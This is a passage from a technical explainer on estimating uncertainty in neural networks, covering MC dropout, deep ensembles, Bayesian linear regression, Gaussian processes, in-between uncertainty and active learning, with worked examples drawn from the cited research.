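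The weights stay the same throughout, so this measure estimates σ²(w) for one w. It suits exploration, since a robot that turns round will find out where the fridge is. It is a poor guide to missing training data. In a type of kitchen that never appeared in training, the predictor might put the fridge in the same wrong place for every noise vector. Feng and colleagues show that their measure matches the true variance on average if the predictor is well trained, but nobody can assume that for such a kitchen. The noise-based warning signal that Hansen and Wang tested has the same limitation.

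### How many passes are enough?

At any given input, the predictions of networks drawn from the approximate posterior q have a fixed standard deviation. Running more passes gives a more precise estimate of it but does not shrink it. To shrink it, the engineer has to change q, usually by training on more data.

How precise s is depends on the shape of the outputs. If they are roughly normal with variance v, then (T − 1)s²/v has a chi-squared distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which has mean T − 1 and variance 2(T − 1). The relative error of s² is therefore √(2/(T − 1)). Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so for the spread it is about

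1 / √(2(T − 1))

This gives an error of 35% for five passes, 24% for 10, 10% for 50 and 7% for 100. Halving the error takes about four times as many passes. Five are plenty to tell A from B, since their spreads differ by a factor of 46, but comparing a spread with a fixed threshold takes many more if the spread is close to the threshold. For a deep ensemble, T is the number of networks, so the usual five leave an error of about 35%, and reducing it requires training more networks.

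Dropout can produce outputs that are far from normally distributed. In the earlier coin model, each pass has a 90% chance of returning 0.5 and otherwise returns 0. Ten passes have a 35% chance of all returning 0.5, in which case their standard deviation would be zero.

The spread is easy to confuse with the standard error of the mean, s/√T, which measures only how precisely the passes have located the average under q. For input B, the standard error is 0.40 metres after five passes. If the spread stays at 0.886 metres, the standard error falls to 0.089 metres after 100 passes and 0.009 metres after 10,000. If it were reported as the model's uncertainty, running more passes could make even the least supported forecast look reliable.

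### Splitting the uncertainty of a classifier

A classifier's passes each return a list of class probabilities. Researchers usually summarise such a list by its entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, where the sum runs over the classes c. With natural logarithms and two classes, the entropy is 0 if one class is certain and 0.693 if both have probability 0.5. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, set out the standard split for passes p₁, …, p_T:

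- predictive entropy (total) = H(average of p₁, …, p_T)
- expected entropy (aleatoric) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_T)
- mutual information (epistemic) = predictive entropy − expected entropy

Mutual information is high when individual passes give confident but conflicting predictions. Depeweg and colleagues show that it equals how much learning the input's true label is expected to reduce the entropy of the distribution over weights. When it is high, labelling that input should rule out many of the candidate networks.

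The five curves from the softmax sketch gave class 1 probabilities of about 1, 1, 0.99, 0.02 and 0 at the distant point x*. Compare them with five passes on an ambiguous photograph that all return the same average, 0.60:

| Input | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant point x* | 0.672 | 0.026 | 0.646 |
| Ambiguous photograph | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0 |

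More training data might settle the answer at x*, but it would not help with the photograph if people also disagree about it.

The law of total variance also applies to class probabilities. The 2026 paper *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* uses the average of p(1 − p) as the aleatoric part and the variance of p as the epistemic part. At x* these are 0.005 and 0.235, so both methods attribute nearly all the uncertainty to disagreement.

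With few passes, the estimate of mutual information is too low on average, while the sample variance is unbiased if it divides by T − 1. Suppose half the networks in q give class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The true mutual information is 0.637 nats. Two passes agree half the time and then give an estimate of 0, so the average estimate is about 0.32.

Christensen and colleagues also found that using few passes rules out some combinations of the two parts. With two passes and two classes, if the predictive entropy is 0.199, the expected entropy must be at least 0.163, whatever the networks are. This arithmetic limit makes confident predictions look mostly aleatoric. It applies only where the expected entropy is below log(2)/T, where T is the number of passes. That threshold is 0.35 for two passes and 0.014 for fifty.

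In tests with deep ensembles and MC dropout on image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% as the networks grew, even though detection of unfamiliar classes improved. The aleatoric part was often better than the epistemic part at detecting those classes, although the epistemic part is the one supposed to reflect a model's lack of knowledge.

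### Does the split hold up?

Several critics think the problem lies in the definitions. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes epistemic uncertainty as the part that can be reduced, which many researchers take to mean reduced by more training data. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition can conflict with using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a ramp has a 50% chance of having a non-slip coating, and whether the robot stops in time depends only on the coating. All the training data comes from a concrete floor, where the coating makes no difference. The mutual information at the ramp is log 2, the maximum for two outcomes. A million more stops on concrete would not change it, but one test on the ramp would reduce it to zero.

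Young argues that engineering practice often takes "reducible" to mean reducible by more data from the usual source, for instance when a system responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting such data. This is a reply to the objection that the word always meant reducible by some data, from some source. The result matters little for detecting unsupported predictions, because the forecast for the ramp is unsupported and a good measure should keep indicating that until someone tests the ramp.

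Young's experiment on ensembles is more worrying because the networks came to agree when they should not have. In a noisy version of the problem, the true mutual information was 0.368. Disagreement among eight separately trained networks, measured on the same scale, fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because they had all learned the same hedged forecast of 50%. This happens when each network trains across many simulated versions of the problem, since hedging then gives the lowest loss. For networks trained on one fixed dataset, Young analysed a linear case and found that disagreement was proportional to the size of the random starting weights, which an engineer chooses. Neither result tests stochastic passes through one network, and sampling networks faithfully from the posterior would have given the right value. But the spread of MC dropout similarly depends on the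 dropout rate.

Bickford Smith and colleagues object that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. For the coin of unknown bias, before the first toss, the predictive entropy is 0.693, the expected entropy is 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.193. If the coin is in fact fair, unlimited tosses will remove none of the predictive entropy. If it lands heads 99% of the time, they will remove 0.637. The 0.193 is an average over the model's distribution of possible biases, so its accuracy depends on that distribution. They propose starting from the decision to be made and how bad each error would be, then defining reducible uncertainty for a stated way of collecting data. They still find mutual information useful for choosing which examples to label next, perhaps because it tracks how much one more label would reveal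 about the weights.

Wimmer and colleagues argued in 2023 that mutual information lacks properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. One is that it should be highest under complete ignorance. A coin known to have either two heads or two tails has a mutual information of 0.693, while a coin about which nothing is known has only 0.193. Another is that it should stay the same when all the probabilities shift by the same amount. Two networks that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020, while two that predict 0.01 and 0.21 have 0.062.

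Alamri and colleagues reply that such measures follow from the choice of loss function. Mutual information comes from logarithmic loss, under which a gap between probabilities matters more near 0 or 1. Squared loss gives the variance instead, which is the same for both pairs of networks. This answers the complaint about shifts, but the variance still fails the requirement about ignorance, because it is also higher for the two-headed or two-tailed coin (0.25) than for the unknown one (0.083). Alamri and colleagues would drop that requirement, because they think what matters is how far the candidate networks' predictions lie from the average prediction.

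*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) argues that the epistemic and aleatoric estimates are strongly correlated because both come from one predictive distribution. It therefore gives each estimate its own parameters, and trains the epistemic estimate to match prediction error and the aleatoric estimate to match persistent ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without hurting predictions, but it is less simple than reading both estimates from the same set of passes.

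Even a perfect split would leave out errors that all the networks share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that existing methods neglect model bias, the error that comes from a model's built-in assumptions. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also separates bias from the variation due to imperfect training and limited data. Ideal training and unlimited data would remove that variation, but the bias would remain until someone corrected the assumptions.

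If the braking network is too small for the task and its average prediction for input A is wrong as a result, a true average of 2.5 metres would make the squared bias 0.25, about 24 times the model's total variance of 0.01037. Jiménez and colleagues count this bias as epistemic uncertainty that current methods miss. Alamri and colleagues treat it as a separate comparison with reality, which requires knowing the true average.

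## Why does the standard deviation rise where training data is sparse?

The standard deviation across passes is a useful warning only if it is larger on the wet ramp than on the concrete floor. The code does not enforce this, so the increase has to follow from the prior, the data and Bayes' theorem. For most networks, no formula shows whether it does. Simpler models, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, have an exact formula for the standard deviation, and much of what it shows carries over to wide neural networks.

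### A model with an exact posterior

Let φ₁(x), …, φ_M(x) be fixed functions of the input, called features, and let φ(x) be the column of their values at x. The model is

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Mφ_M(x)

The engineer picks the features beforehand, so only the weights are uncertain. Statisticians call this Bayesian linear regression because the output is linear in the weights, even when the features are nonlinear in the input. Rasmussen and Williams derive its posterior in the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006).

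Suppose the prior on the weights is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix S, and each observation y_n equals f(x_n) plus normal noise of variance σ². Apart from a constant, the log of the posterior is then

−½ wᵀS⁻¹w − (1/2σ²) × [(y₁ − φ(x₁)ᵀw)² + … + (y_N − φ(x_N)ᵀw)²]

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. The expression is quadratic in w, so the posterior is another normal distribution. Collecting the terms that contain w twice gives −½ wᵀAw, with

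A = S⁻¹ + (1/σ²) × [φ(x₁)φ(x₁)ᵀ + … + φ(x_N)φ(x_N)ᵀ]

The inverse of a variance is a precision, and A is the precision of the posterior. It consists of the prior precision plus one contribution from each training example. Each φφᵀ is an outer product, a table whose entry in row i and column j is φ_i times φ_j. The posterior covariance of the weights is A⁻¹, so the variance of f(x) is

epistemic variance at x = φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x)

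If the stochastic passes sampled this posterior exactly, their s² would estimate this quantity. Every new example adds to A, so new data can lower the variance at a point or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The outcomes y_n do not appear in A, so, as Rasmussen and Williams point out, the variance depends on the locations of the measurements and not on their values.

### Fitting a line

With the features 1 and x, the two weights are the intercept and slope of a line. Give both a standard normal prior, set the noise standard deviation to 0.1, and take observations at x = −1, 0 and 1. The noise precision is 1/0.01 = 100. In the summed outer products, the entry for the intercept is 3, the entry for the slope is (−1)² + 0² + 1² = 2, and the off-diagonal entries cancel. Hence A has 1 + 300 = 301 and 1 + 200 = 201 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and

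variance at x = 1/301 + x²/201

The spread is 0.058 at x = 0, 0.091 at x = 1 and 0.71 at x = 10. Lines that pass close to all three observations differ slightly in slope, and a small difference in slope becomes a large difference in height far from the data.

The spreads would be the same if the three measurements had been 0, 5 and 0, which no line fits to within the noise. The spread of 0.71 is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the true function is a line.

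Removing the observation at x = 0 makes both diagonal entries of A equal to 201. The spread is then 0.071 at x = 0 and 0.100 at x = ±1. It is lowest at x = 0, even though there is no longer an observation there. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that exact inference for a linear model always gives a convex variance, which cannot bulge upward between two points. This is correct for a line, because accurate measurements at both ends also determine its height between them.

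With the original three observations, adding x² as a third feature, again with a standard normal prior, raises the spread at x = 10 from 0.71 to 12, because parabolas that nearly agree at −1, 0 and 1 can diverge farther out. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) describes the opposite mistake, in which a model with too little flexibility has low uncertainty far from its data. The usual remedy is to add features.

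### Three bumps

More features help only if they cover the place in question. For example, the features could be three bumps centred at x = −2, 0 and 2. Each bump equals 1 at points less than one unit from its centre and 0 elsewhere, so they never overlap. The prior variance of each weight is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and there are four observations at x = −2, four at x = 2 and none in between.

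Because the bumps do not overlap, A is again diagonal. Each outer bump has the entry 1 + 4 × 4 = 17, and the middle one keeps its prior value of 1. The spread is therefore

| Input | Active feature | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| x = −2 or 2 | outer bump, four observations | √(1/17) = 0.24 |
| x = 0 | middle bump, no observations | 1 |
| x = 4 | none | 0 |

The inputs 0 and 4 are both two units from the nearest observation. At 0, the model's spread is four times its spread at the data, which is a useful warning for an engineer. At 4, every feature is zero, so f(4) = 0 whatever the weights are, and all the sampled functions give the same value even though no measurement supports it. The same is true at x = 4,000.

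So "sparse" must mean sparse in the model's features. The variance at x is high if φ(x) has a large component in a direction that the training examples' features hardly cover. Distance between inputs matters only to the extent that their features differ.

The features also determine whether more data at the same points reduces the spread elsewhere. Repeating the line experiment with 100 observations at each of the three points reduces the spread at x = 10 from 0.71 to 0.07, even though none of the observations are near x = 10. In the bump model, a million more observations at −2 and 2 would leave the spread at x = 0 at exactly 1. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the limit for Bayesian linear regression, where the total predictive variance falls to the noise variance σ² as the number of examples grows. For the middle bump, that limit holds only if some of the new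 examples fall within it.

The defect seen in the outermost region also occurs in the relevance vector machine, a method used in practice that Tipping introduced in 2001. The machine commonly starts with one smooth bump on each training input and removes most of them during training. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, showed that the machine's model uncertainty is greatest near the centres of the remaining bumps and shrinks to zero far from them, which they concluded was the reverse of what anyone would want.

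Their repair adds one more bump at prediction time, centred on the input being forecast, so the function can always vary there. The bump's prior variance equals the variance of the training outcomes. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the average negative log probability of held-out prices, where lower is better, fell from 0.469 to 0.408. The squared error hardly changed, from 0.138 to 0.135, so the gain came mostly from better error bars. The held-out houses came from the same dataset as the training houses, so this test measures the quality of the error bars in general, not their behaviour far from the training data. With the repair, each forecast needs the whole training set.

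A model's uncertainty may not grow away from the data even if its features extend everywhere. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela saw this in the unrepaired model when they also tried functions that keep growing with distance from their centres.

### Infinitely many features

Another remedy is to put bumps everywhere. With bell-shaped bumps of width λ at evenly spaced centres along the whole input line, and prior variances scaled down as their number increases, Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela show that the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) tends to a constant times

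exp(−(x − x′)² / 4λ²)

No input is now beyond the last bump, and the prior variance is the same everywhere.

Nobody can store infinitely many weights, but the variance formula has an equivalent form that does without them. Define the covariance function, or kernel, as k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀSφ(x′), which is how strongly the prior ties the outputs at two inputs together. Then

variance at x = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

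Here k on its own is the column vector of covariances between x and the N training inputs, K is the matrix of covariances among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. As the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, the first term is the uncertainty before any data. The second term is the amount by which the data reduces that uncertainty.

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify it completely. Bayesian linear regression is one example, and the infinite row of bumps gives another, with the squared-exponential kernel.

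With a single observation at x₁, the formula reduces to

variance at x = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

An observation lowers the standard deviation of a prediction elsewhere to the extent that the model expects the two outputs to vary together. For example, a model might describe this covariance with the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between inputs. After one observation with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction's standard deviation is 0.10 at the observed input, 0.80 one unit away and 0.99 two units away. Farther out, it approaches its prior value of 1.

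The formula also works one observation at a time, with the current posterior in place of the prior. For the fitted line, one measurement at x = 10 would cut the spread there from 0.71 to 0.10. In the bump model, measurements at −2 and 2 do not reduce the spread at 0, because the middle bump has zero covariance with the outer bumps.

The next table compares three models, all with observations at −1, 0 and 1 and noise of 0.1:

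| Model | Spread at x = 0 | At x = 1 | At x = 10 | At x = 10 before any data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.058 | 0.091 | 0.71 | 10.0 |
| Parabola | 0.099 | 0.100 | 12.1 | 100.5 |
| Squared-exponential Gaussian process | 0.099 | 0.099 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At x = 10, the data has not narrowed the Gaussian process's spread at all, while it has reduced the parabola's by a factor of eight. The parabola's spread is still twelve times as large. Spread depends on both how widely the prior let the functions range and how far the data narrowed them, so comparing spreads between different models is risky, even when both models are exact.

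How quickly the standard deviation rises away from the data depends on the length-scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a Gaussian process with length-scale 1 and noise of 0.1, then fitted it with other length-scales. At 0.3, the error bars grew rapidly away from the data, and the fitted noise dropped to 0.00005 because a wiggly function could pass through nearly every point. At 3, the fitted function varied slowly and the fitted noise rose to 0.89. The wrong length-scale thus shifted variation between the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the uncertainty. The data was clearly more probable under the true settings, so an engineer can often detect such an error if the data is dense enough to show how fast the function varies.

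### Hidden layers as features

In a network that predicts a number, the last layer usually computes a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. If all the earlier weights were fixed, the network would be a Bayesian linear regression with the hidden units as features, and the exact formula would apply. Similarity between inputs would then depend on the hidden values that the earlier layers compute. If the wet ramp and the concrete floor had the same hidden values, the formula would give both the same spread, however different they look to a person.

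In a BNN the earlier weights are random too, so the features themselves change from pass to pass. Gal and Ghahramani connect this to Gaussian processes through the kernel

k(x, x′) = average over random w and b of h(w·x + b) × h(w·x′ + b)

where h is the unit's non-linearity, the fixed curve that it applies to its weighted input. Replacing the average with K random draws gives the kernel of a network with K hidden units.

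The link to a Gaussian process becomes exact in the limit of infinite network width. Under the prior, the output is a sum of many independent contributions, one per hidden unit, and such sums tend to a normal distribution. Neal proved this for one hidden layer in his 1995 thesis, and later researchers extended it to deep, convolutional and recurrent networks and to transformers. Foong and colleagues report that, for regression with normal noise, the posterior also converges to that of the Gaussian process.

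The result requires weight variances that shrink as the layer gets wider. Foong and colleagues calculate that with a standard normal prior on every weight, a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin. Engineers typically rescale the data to a standard deviation of 1, so with that prior, any spread far from the data would mostly reflect a badly chosen prior.

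Real networks are finite, and Gal and Ghahramani caution that properties of the infinite limit do not easily carry over to them. The evidence from small problems is encouraging, though. Foong and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on two separate clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space. They sampled its posterior with HMC and compared the result with the limiting Gaussian process. The two were almost indistinguishable, and in both the standard deviation was markedly larger between the clusters than at them. Mean-field variational inference and MC dropout missed this rise. The rise depends on the hidden units, because a linear model on the raw inputs has convex variance, which cannot peak between the clusters.

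How the standard deviation behaves far from the training data depends on the network's non-linearity. Two common choices are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which levels off at −1 and 1. For a single input x, a standard normal weight and no offset, the average squared output of a ReLU unit is x²/2. If the network has K hidden units and its last-layer weights have variance 1/K, the prior standard deviation of its output is |x|/√2, which grows without limit. The square of a tanh output never exceeds 1, so the prior standard deviation of a tanh network with the same last-layer variance never exceeds 1 either, and data can only reduce it. Far enough from the data, nearly every tanh unit has levelled off, so moving further hardly changes the units' outputs or the standard deviation.

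### The Mauna Loa experiment

Gal and Ghahramani saw this difference in their Mauna Loa test of MC dropout. Their networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU or tanh units and dropped each unit with probability 0.1 or 0.2. They trained the networks for a million steps and drew forecasts from 1,000 passes, although they noted that ten already gave a reasonable estimate. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel.

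Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rises and falls every year, and none of the models continued that cycle beyond the training data. With dropout off, the network predicted a senseless value of 0, which is the average of the record in the units used. The Gaussian process's mean was no better, but its standard deviation grew, as did MC dropout's. Gal and Ghahramani point out that a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel would have captured the cycle, so the choice of kernel affects the predicted mean as well as the standard deviation.

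With the same data and sampling method, the spread kept increasing with distance from the data in a network with ReLU units but stayed bounded in one with tanh units. For the tanh network, Gal and Ghahramani shaded eight standard deviations on either side of the mean, instead of the usual two, to make the spread visible. Anyone who reused the ReLU network's alarm threshold on the tanh network would probably have missed the extrapolation.

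The tanh networks provide some evidence against the objection that an arbitrary dropout rate fixes the spread. Early in training, networks with a dropout probability of 0.1 had a smaller spread than those with 0.2, as one would expect if the masks alone determined it, but by the end the two were almost indistinguishable. Gal and Ghahramani took this as a sign that the networks had converged to the Gaussian process they approximate. This weakens the objection without removing it, because they tested two similar rates on one small dataset and judged the match from plots. In a companion test on solar irradiance, the spread of a ReLU network increased over stretches removed from the record, but they still found the network overconfident.

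Gal and Ghahramani accept that the size of the standard deviation can't be compared directly across models, because its scale depends on the kernel. They suggest ranking each new standard deviation among those on the training data. A value of 5 is high if nearly all training inputs have values between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have values between 10 and 15. Ranking would put the tanh and ReLU networks on a common scale, as long as the standard deviation rises even slightly outside the data. Beyond the last of the three bumps, ranking would be misleading, because a standard deviation of 0 would make the prediction look better supported than those at every training input.

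## Why can approximate methods stay confident in gaps between data?

The wet ramp is outside the range of the warehouse robot's data, but a prediction can also lack support in a gap within that range. Suppose the robot has recorded thousands of stops with an empty tray and thousands with a 50-kilogram load, but none in between. It has no measurements of how the brakes behave at 25 kilograms, so the spread of its predictions should be larger there than at either recorded load. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this in-between uncertainty. Mean-field variational inference and MC dropout often fail to produce it, and in some networks with one hidden layer they cannot.

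### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with a single input x and two hidden units. One unit outputs relu(x), which is x for positive x and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs relu(−x). Both output weights are 1, and dropout removes each unit with probability 0.5:

f(x) = z₁ relu(x) + z₂ relu(−x)

Each mask z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At most one unit is active at any x, so a pass returns either |x| or 0. The variance is 0.25x², so the spread is 0.5|x|, which is 0.5 at x = −1 and x = 1 but 0 at x = 0. If the training data lay at −1 and 1, all the passes would agree in the middle of the gap. Changing the output weights would not help, because both units output 0 at x = 0.

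### Why dropout's variance is convex

Foong and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout isn't applied to the inputs, the variance across passes is a convex function of the input. Between any two of its points, a convex curve never rises above the straight line joining them, so the variance in a gap can't exceed the larger of the variances at its two ends.

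The proof takes a few lines. Write the output as

f(x) = b + w₁z₁ relu(a₁(x)) + … + w_K z_K relu(a_K(x))

where a_i(x) is the weighted input to unit i, a linear function of x plus a constant. Since dropout does not touch the inputs, a_i(x) is the same in every pass. Only the masks vary. They are independent, each with variance p(1 − p), so the variances of the terms add up:

Var f(x) = p(1 − p) × [w₁² relu(a₁(x))² + … + w_K² relu(a_K(x))²]

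The function relu(a)² is 0 for negative a and a² for positive a, so it is convex. It stays convex when a is a linear function of x, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative multipliers is also convex.

This argument does not depend on how the network was trained, so a better optimiser, a different prior or more data at the two ends would not remove the limit. It does depend on the non-linearity, because the proof works for any unit whose squared output is convex. This excludes tanh, whose square levels off.

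The proof also needs the output weights to vary independently. Suppose three units compute relu(x + 1), relu(x) and relu(x − 1), and each pass gives them the output weights t, −2t and t, with t drawn from a standard normal distribution. Their sum is a triangle of height t between −1 and 1 and exactly 0 everywhere else. Drawing the three weights independently, with the same standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1, gives a very different result:

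| Input | Spread with linked weights | Spread with independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 2.83 |

With linked weights, the three contributions cancel at x = 1, so the network can fit data there and still vary in the gap. With independent weights they don't cancel, so training has to narrow the weight distributions to fit the data, which also removes the spread in the gap.

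Foong and colleagues confirmed this in their workshop paper on a one-dimensional problem with two clusters of data. They fixed the first-layer weights at their best-fitting values and gave only the output weights a distribution. Treating the output weights as independent produced a convex variance, while the exact posterior over the same weights, which includes their correlations, produced a variance that rose between the clusters.

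### The limit on mean-field inference

Mean-field inference also randomises the weights leading into the hidden units, and its variance need not be convex. Foong and colleagues proved a looser limit for it, again for one hidden layer of ReLU units. Let p and q be two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a straight line through it, and let r be a point on that line closer to the origin than either. Then

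Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

The same holds if the line crosses, at a right angle, a plane where one input coordinate is zero, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. If the spread is 0.1 at both p and q, it can be at most √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14 at r.

The proof uses the law of total variance to split the variance into two parts. The part from the output weights is convex, for the same reason as before, and the part from the first layer is a sum over hidden units. Along one of these lines, each unit's variance grows in one of the two directions away from the origin or plane, and is at least as large on that side as at the same distance on the other. Each unit therefore contributes at least as much variance at p or at q as it does at r.

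This limit applies to any method that gives the weights independent normal distributions, however it fits them. The theorem covers only particular lines, but engineers often center their data at the origin, which puts many gaps there. The problem also seems to occur in cases the theorem doesn't cover. In tests with five inputs and clusters at random positions, Foong and colleagues found that mean-field inference and MC dropout were often more confident between the clusters than at them.

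Dropping inputs as well as hidden units does not solve the problem. The variance is no longer convex, but at the origin it still can't exceed the highest variance among any set of points that surround the origin. Input dropout also limits how confident the network can be at the data points themselves. With a single input and a drop probability of 0.5, the input is dropped in half the passes. If the mean predictions at two values of the input differ by 1, the variance at one of them must be at least 0.25, no matter how many layers the network has.

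### Is the approximation to blame?

A convex variance can be correct, since exact inference for a straight line also produces one. The approximation is at fault only if, in the gap, the variance of the same network's exact posterior has a rise that the approximation misses. In the two-cluster test described in the previous section, HMC and the limiting Gaussian process both showed such a rise, which indicates that the exact posterior has one and the approximation misses it.

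Foong and colleagues measured the error with an overconfidence ratio, the Gaussian process's spread divided by the method's spread, at 300 points on the line between the clusters. They tried networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units. For both mean-field inference and MC dropout, the ratio often reached about 10 in the gap and fell somewhat below 1 at the data. Adding layers did not help. With a narrower prior, both methods were less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data. They ran HMC only on networks with one and two hidden layers, because convergence was hard to ensure in larger ones, and its results stayed close to the Gaussian process. The evidence against the approximations is therefore strongest for small networks, where HMC and the Gaussian process agree.

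### Deeper networks

The two limits disappear with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that a network with two hidden ReLU layers can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance as closely as desired over a bounded region of inputs. This holds both for independent normal weights and for MC dropout that doesn't drop inputs.

For normal weights, the construction needs only two units in the second layer. Let g(x) be the desired mean and h(x) the desired variance. The earlier weights have almost no variance, so they act like an ordinary network, which can make the first unit output g(x) plus a constant that keeps it positive, and the second output √h(x). The first unit's output weight has mean 1 and almost no variance, and the output layer's bias subtracts the constant. The second unit's output weight is a standard normal draw ε. Each pass then returns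 roughly g(x) + ε√h(x), which has the desired mean and variance.

Dropout can't make individual weights nearly fixed, so the construction for dropout uses pairs of identical units with output weights of 1 and −1. When dropout keeps or removes both units, the pair adds nothing to the output. When it removes only one, the output moves up or down. The pair therefore adds variance without changing the mean.

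The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Foong and colleagues tested whether a good starting point would help. They first trained networks with two hidden layers to match the mean and variance of a Gaussian process whose uncertainty rose in the gap. They then gradually switched to each method's usual training objective, and finally trained for another 100,000 steps on that objective alone. The rise disappeared even though the networks had started close to a good solution, so the objective must be at least partly responsible.

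The form of the ELBO suggests a reason. The gap contains no training examples, so a larger spread there does not improve the fit, while the penalty for moving away from the prior can be large. Narrowing one weight's distribution to 1% of its prior width adds at least 4.1 nats to this penalty. A network with one input and two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,701 weights and offsets, so narrowing most of them, as the construction above would, could add around 10,000 nats. A solution that leaves more weights near the prior can easily have a higher ELBO, even if its spread does not increase in the gap.

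Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that mean-field inference becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. Foong and colleagues note that this argument relied on measures such as accuracy on large image datasets and closeness to HMC samples in weight space. A network can do well on both and still be overconfident in a gap between data.

### Choosing measurements for a ship's engine

Active learning lets a model choose which examples to label next, usually those it is most uncertain about. If the spread of its predictions is too small in a gap, it may never select examples there. Foong and colleagues tested this on Naval, a ship propulsion dataset with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. They started with five random examples, repeatedly added the one with the highest predictive variance, and retrained the model from scratch each time. After 50 additions, they compared the test error with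 that of the same model given randomly chosen examples. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

| Method | One layer, active | One layer, random | Three layers, active | Three layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

For the Gaussian process, choosing training points by uncertainty cut the error to a third or less. In networks with one hidden layer, the same strategy gave mean-field inference six times the error of random choice, and MC dropout three times. With three hidden layers the increase was smaller, but even then only MC dropout did better than with random choice.

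The examples that each model selected help to explain the errors. Naval's inputs form clusters at different distances from the origin, and the inner clusters lie roughly between the outer ones. The one-layer mean-field network selected no examples from many of the clusters, including all of those closest to the origin. It was most confident about inner clusters from which it had selected nothing, and least confident about outer clusters from which it had selected heavily.

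Naval is an unusually hard case. Foong and colleagues chose it because they had already seen active learning fail on it, and most of its variation lies along a single direction, which makes gaps between examples more likely. Their workshop paper gives a better idea of how common the problem is because it covers nine public regression datasets. They sorted each dataset by one input at a time and held out the middle third for testing. The gaps caused disastrous predictions on only two datasets, Naval and Energy.

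### Does dropout notice repeated data?

Another reason MC dropout failed on Naval is that its spread did not fall at clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept selecting examples similar to those it had. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) had proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that more data need not reduce dropout's spread. If an engineer copies every training example a thousand times, keeping the dropout rate and weight decay fixed, the distribution of dropout's predictions does not change. The training loss is an average over the examples, so copying them changes neither the loss nor the best weights, and the masks still come from the same fixed distribution.

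In an exact posterior, repeated measurements count as further evidence. In the earlier model with three bumps, four observations at an outer bump gave a spread of 0.24 there, and forty with the same average would reduce it to 0.08. Osband and colleagues admit that their result is somewhat contrived, since real datasets rarely consist of exact copies. Their main concern is that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

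Foong and colleagues point out that the weight decay should not stay fixed, because the Bayesian derivation of dropout makes it inversely proportional to the number of examples. Copying the dataset would therefore change the loss and the trained weights. The proof as stated then no longer applies, but the spread does not necessarily fall. In the earlier coin model, weight decay pulls the trained weight slightly below the observed share of heads. More tosses weaken this pull, so the weight rises a little, and the spread rises with it. On Naval, Foong and colleagues scaled the weight decay this way, and dropout still did not become more certain about the clusters it had sampled.

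Adjusting the dropout rate has a much larger effect. After 1,000 tosses, the coin model would have about the right spread if the chance of dropping the weight were 0.001 instead of 0.1. Concrete Dropout, which Gal, Hron and Kendall introduced in 2017, learns the rate from the data. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but note that there is no guarantee about how quickly it improves or how far it remains from exact inference. Learning the rate does not fix the misplaced confidence in gaps, because the convexity proof holds for any dropout rate.

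### Letting the weights vary together

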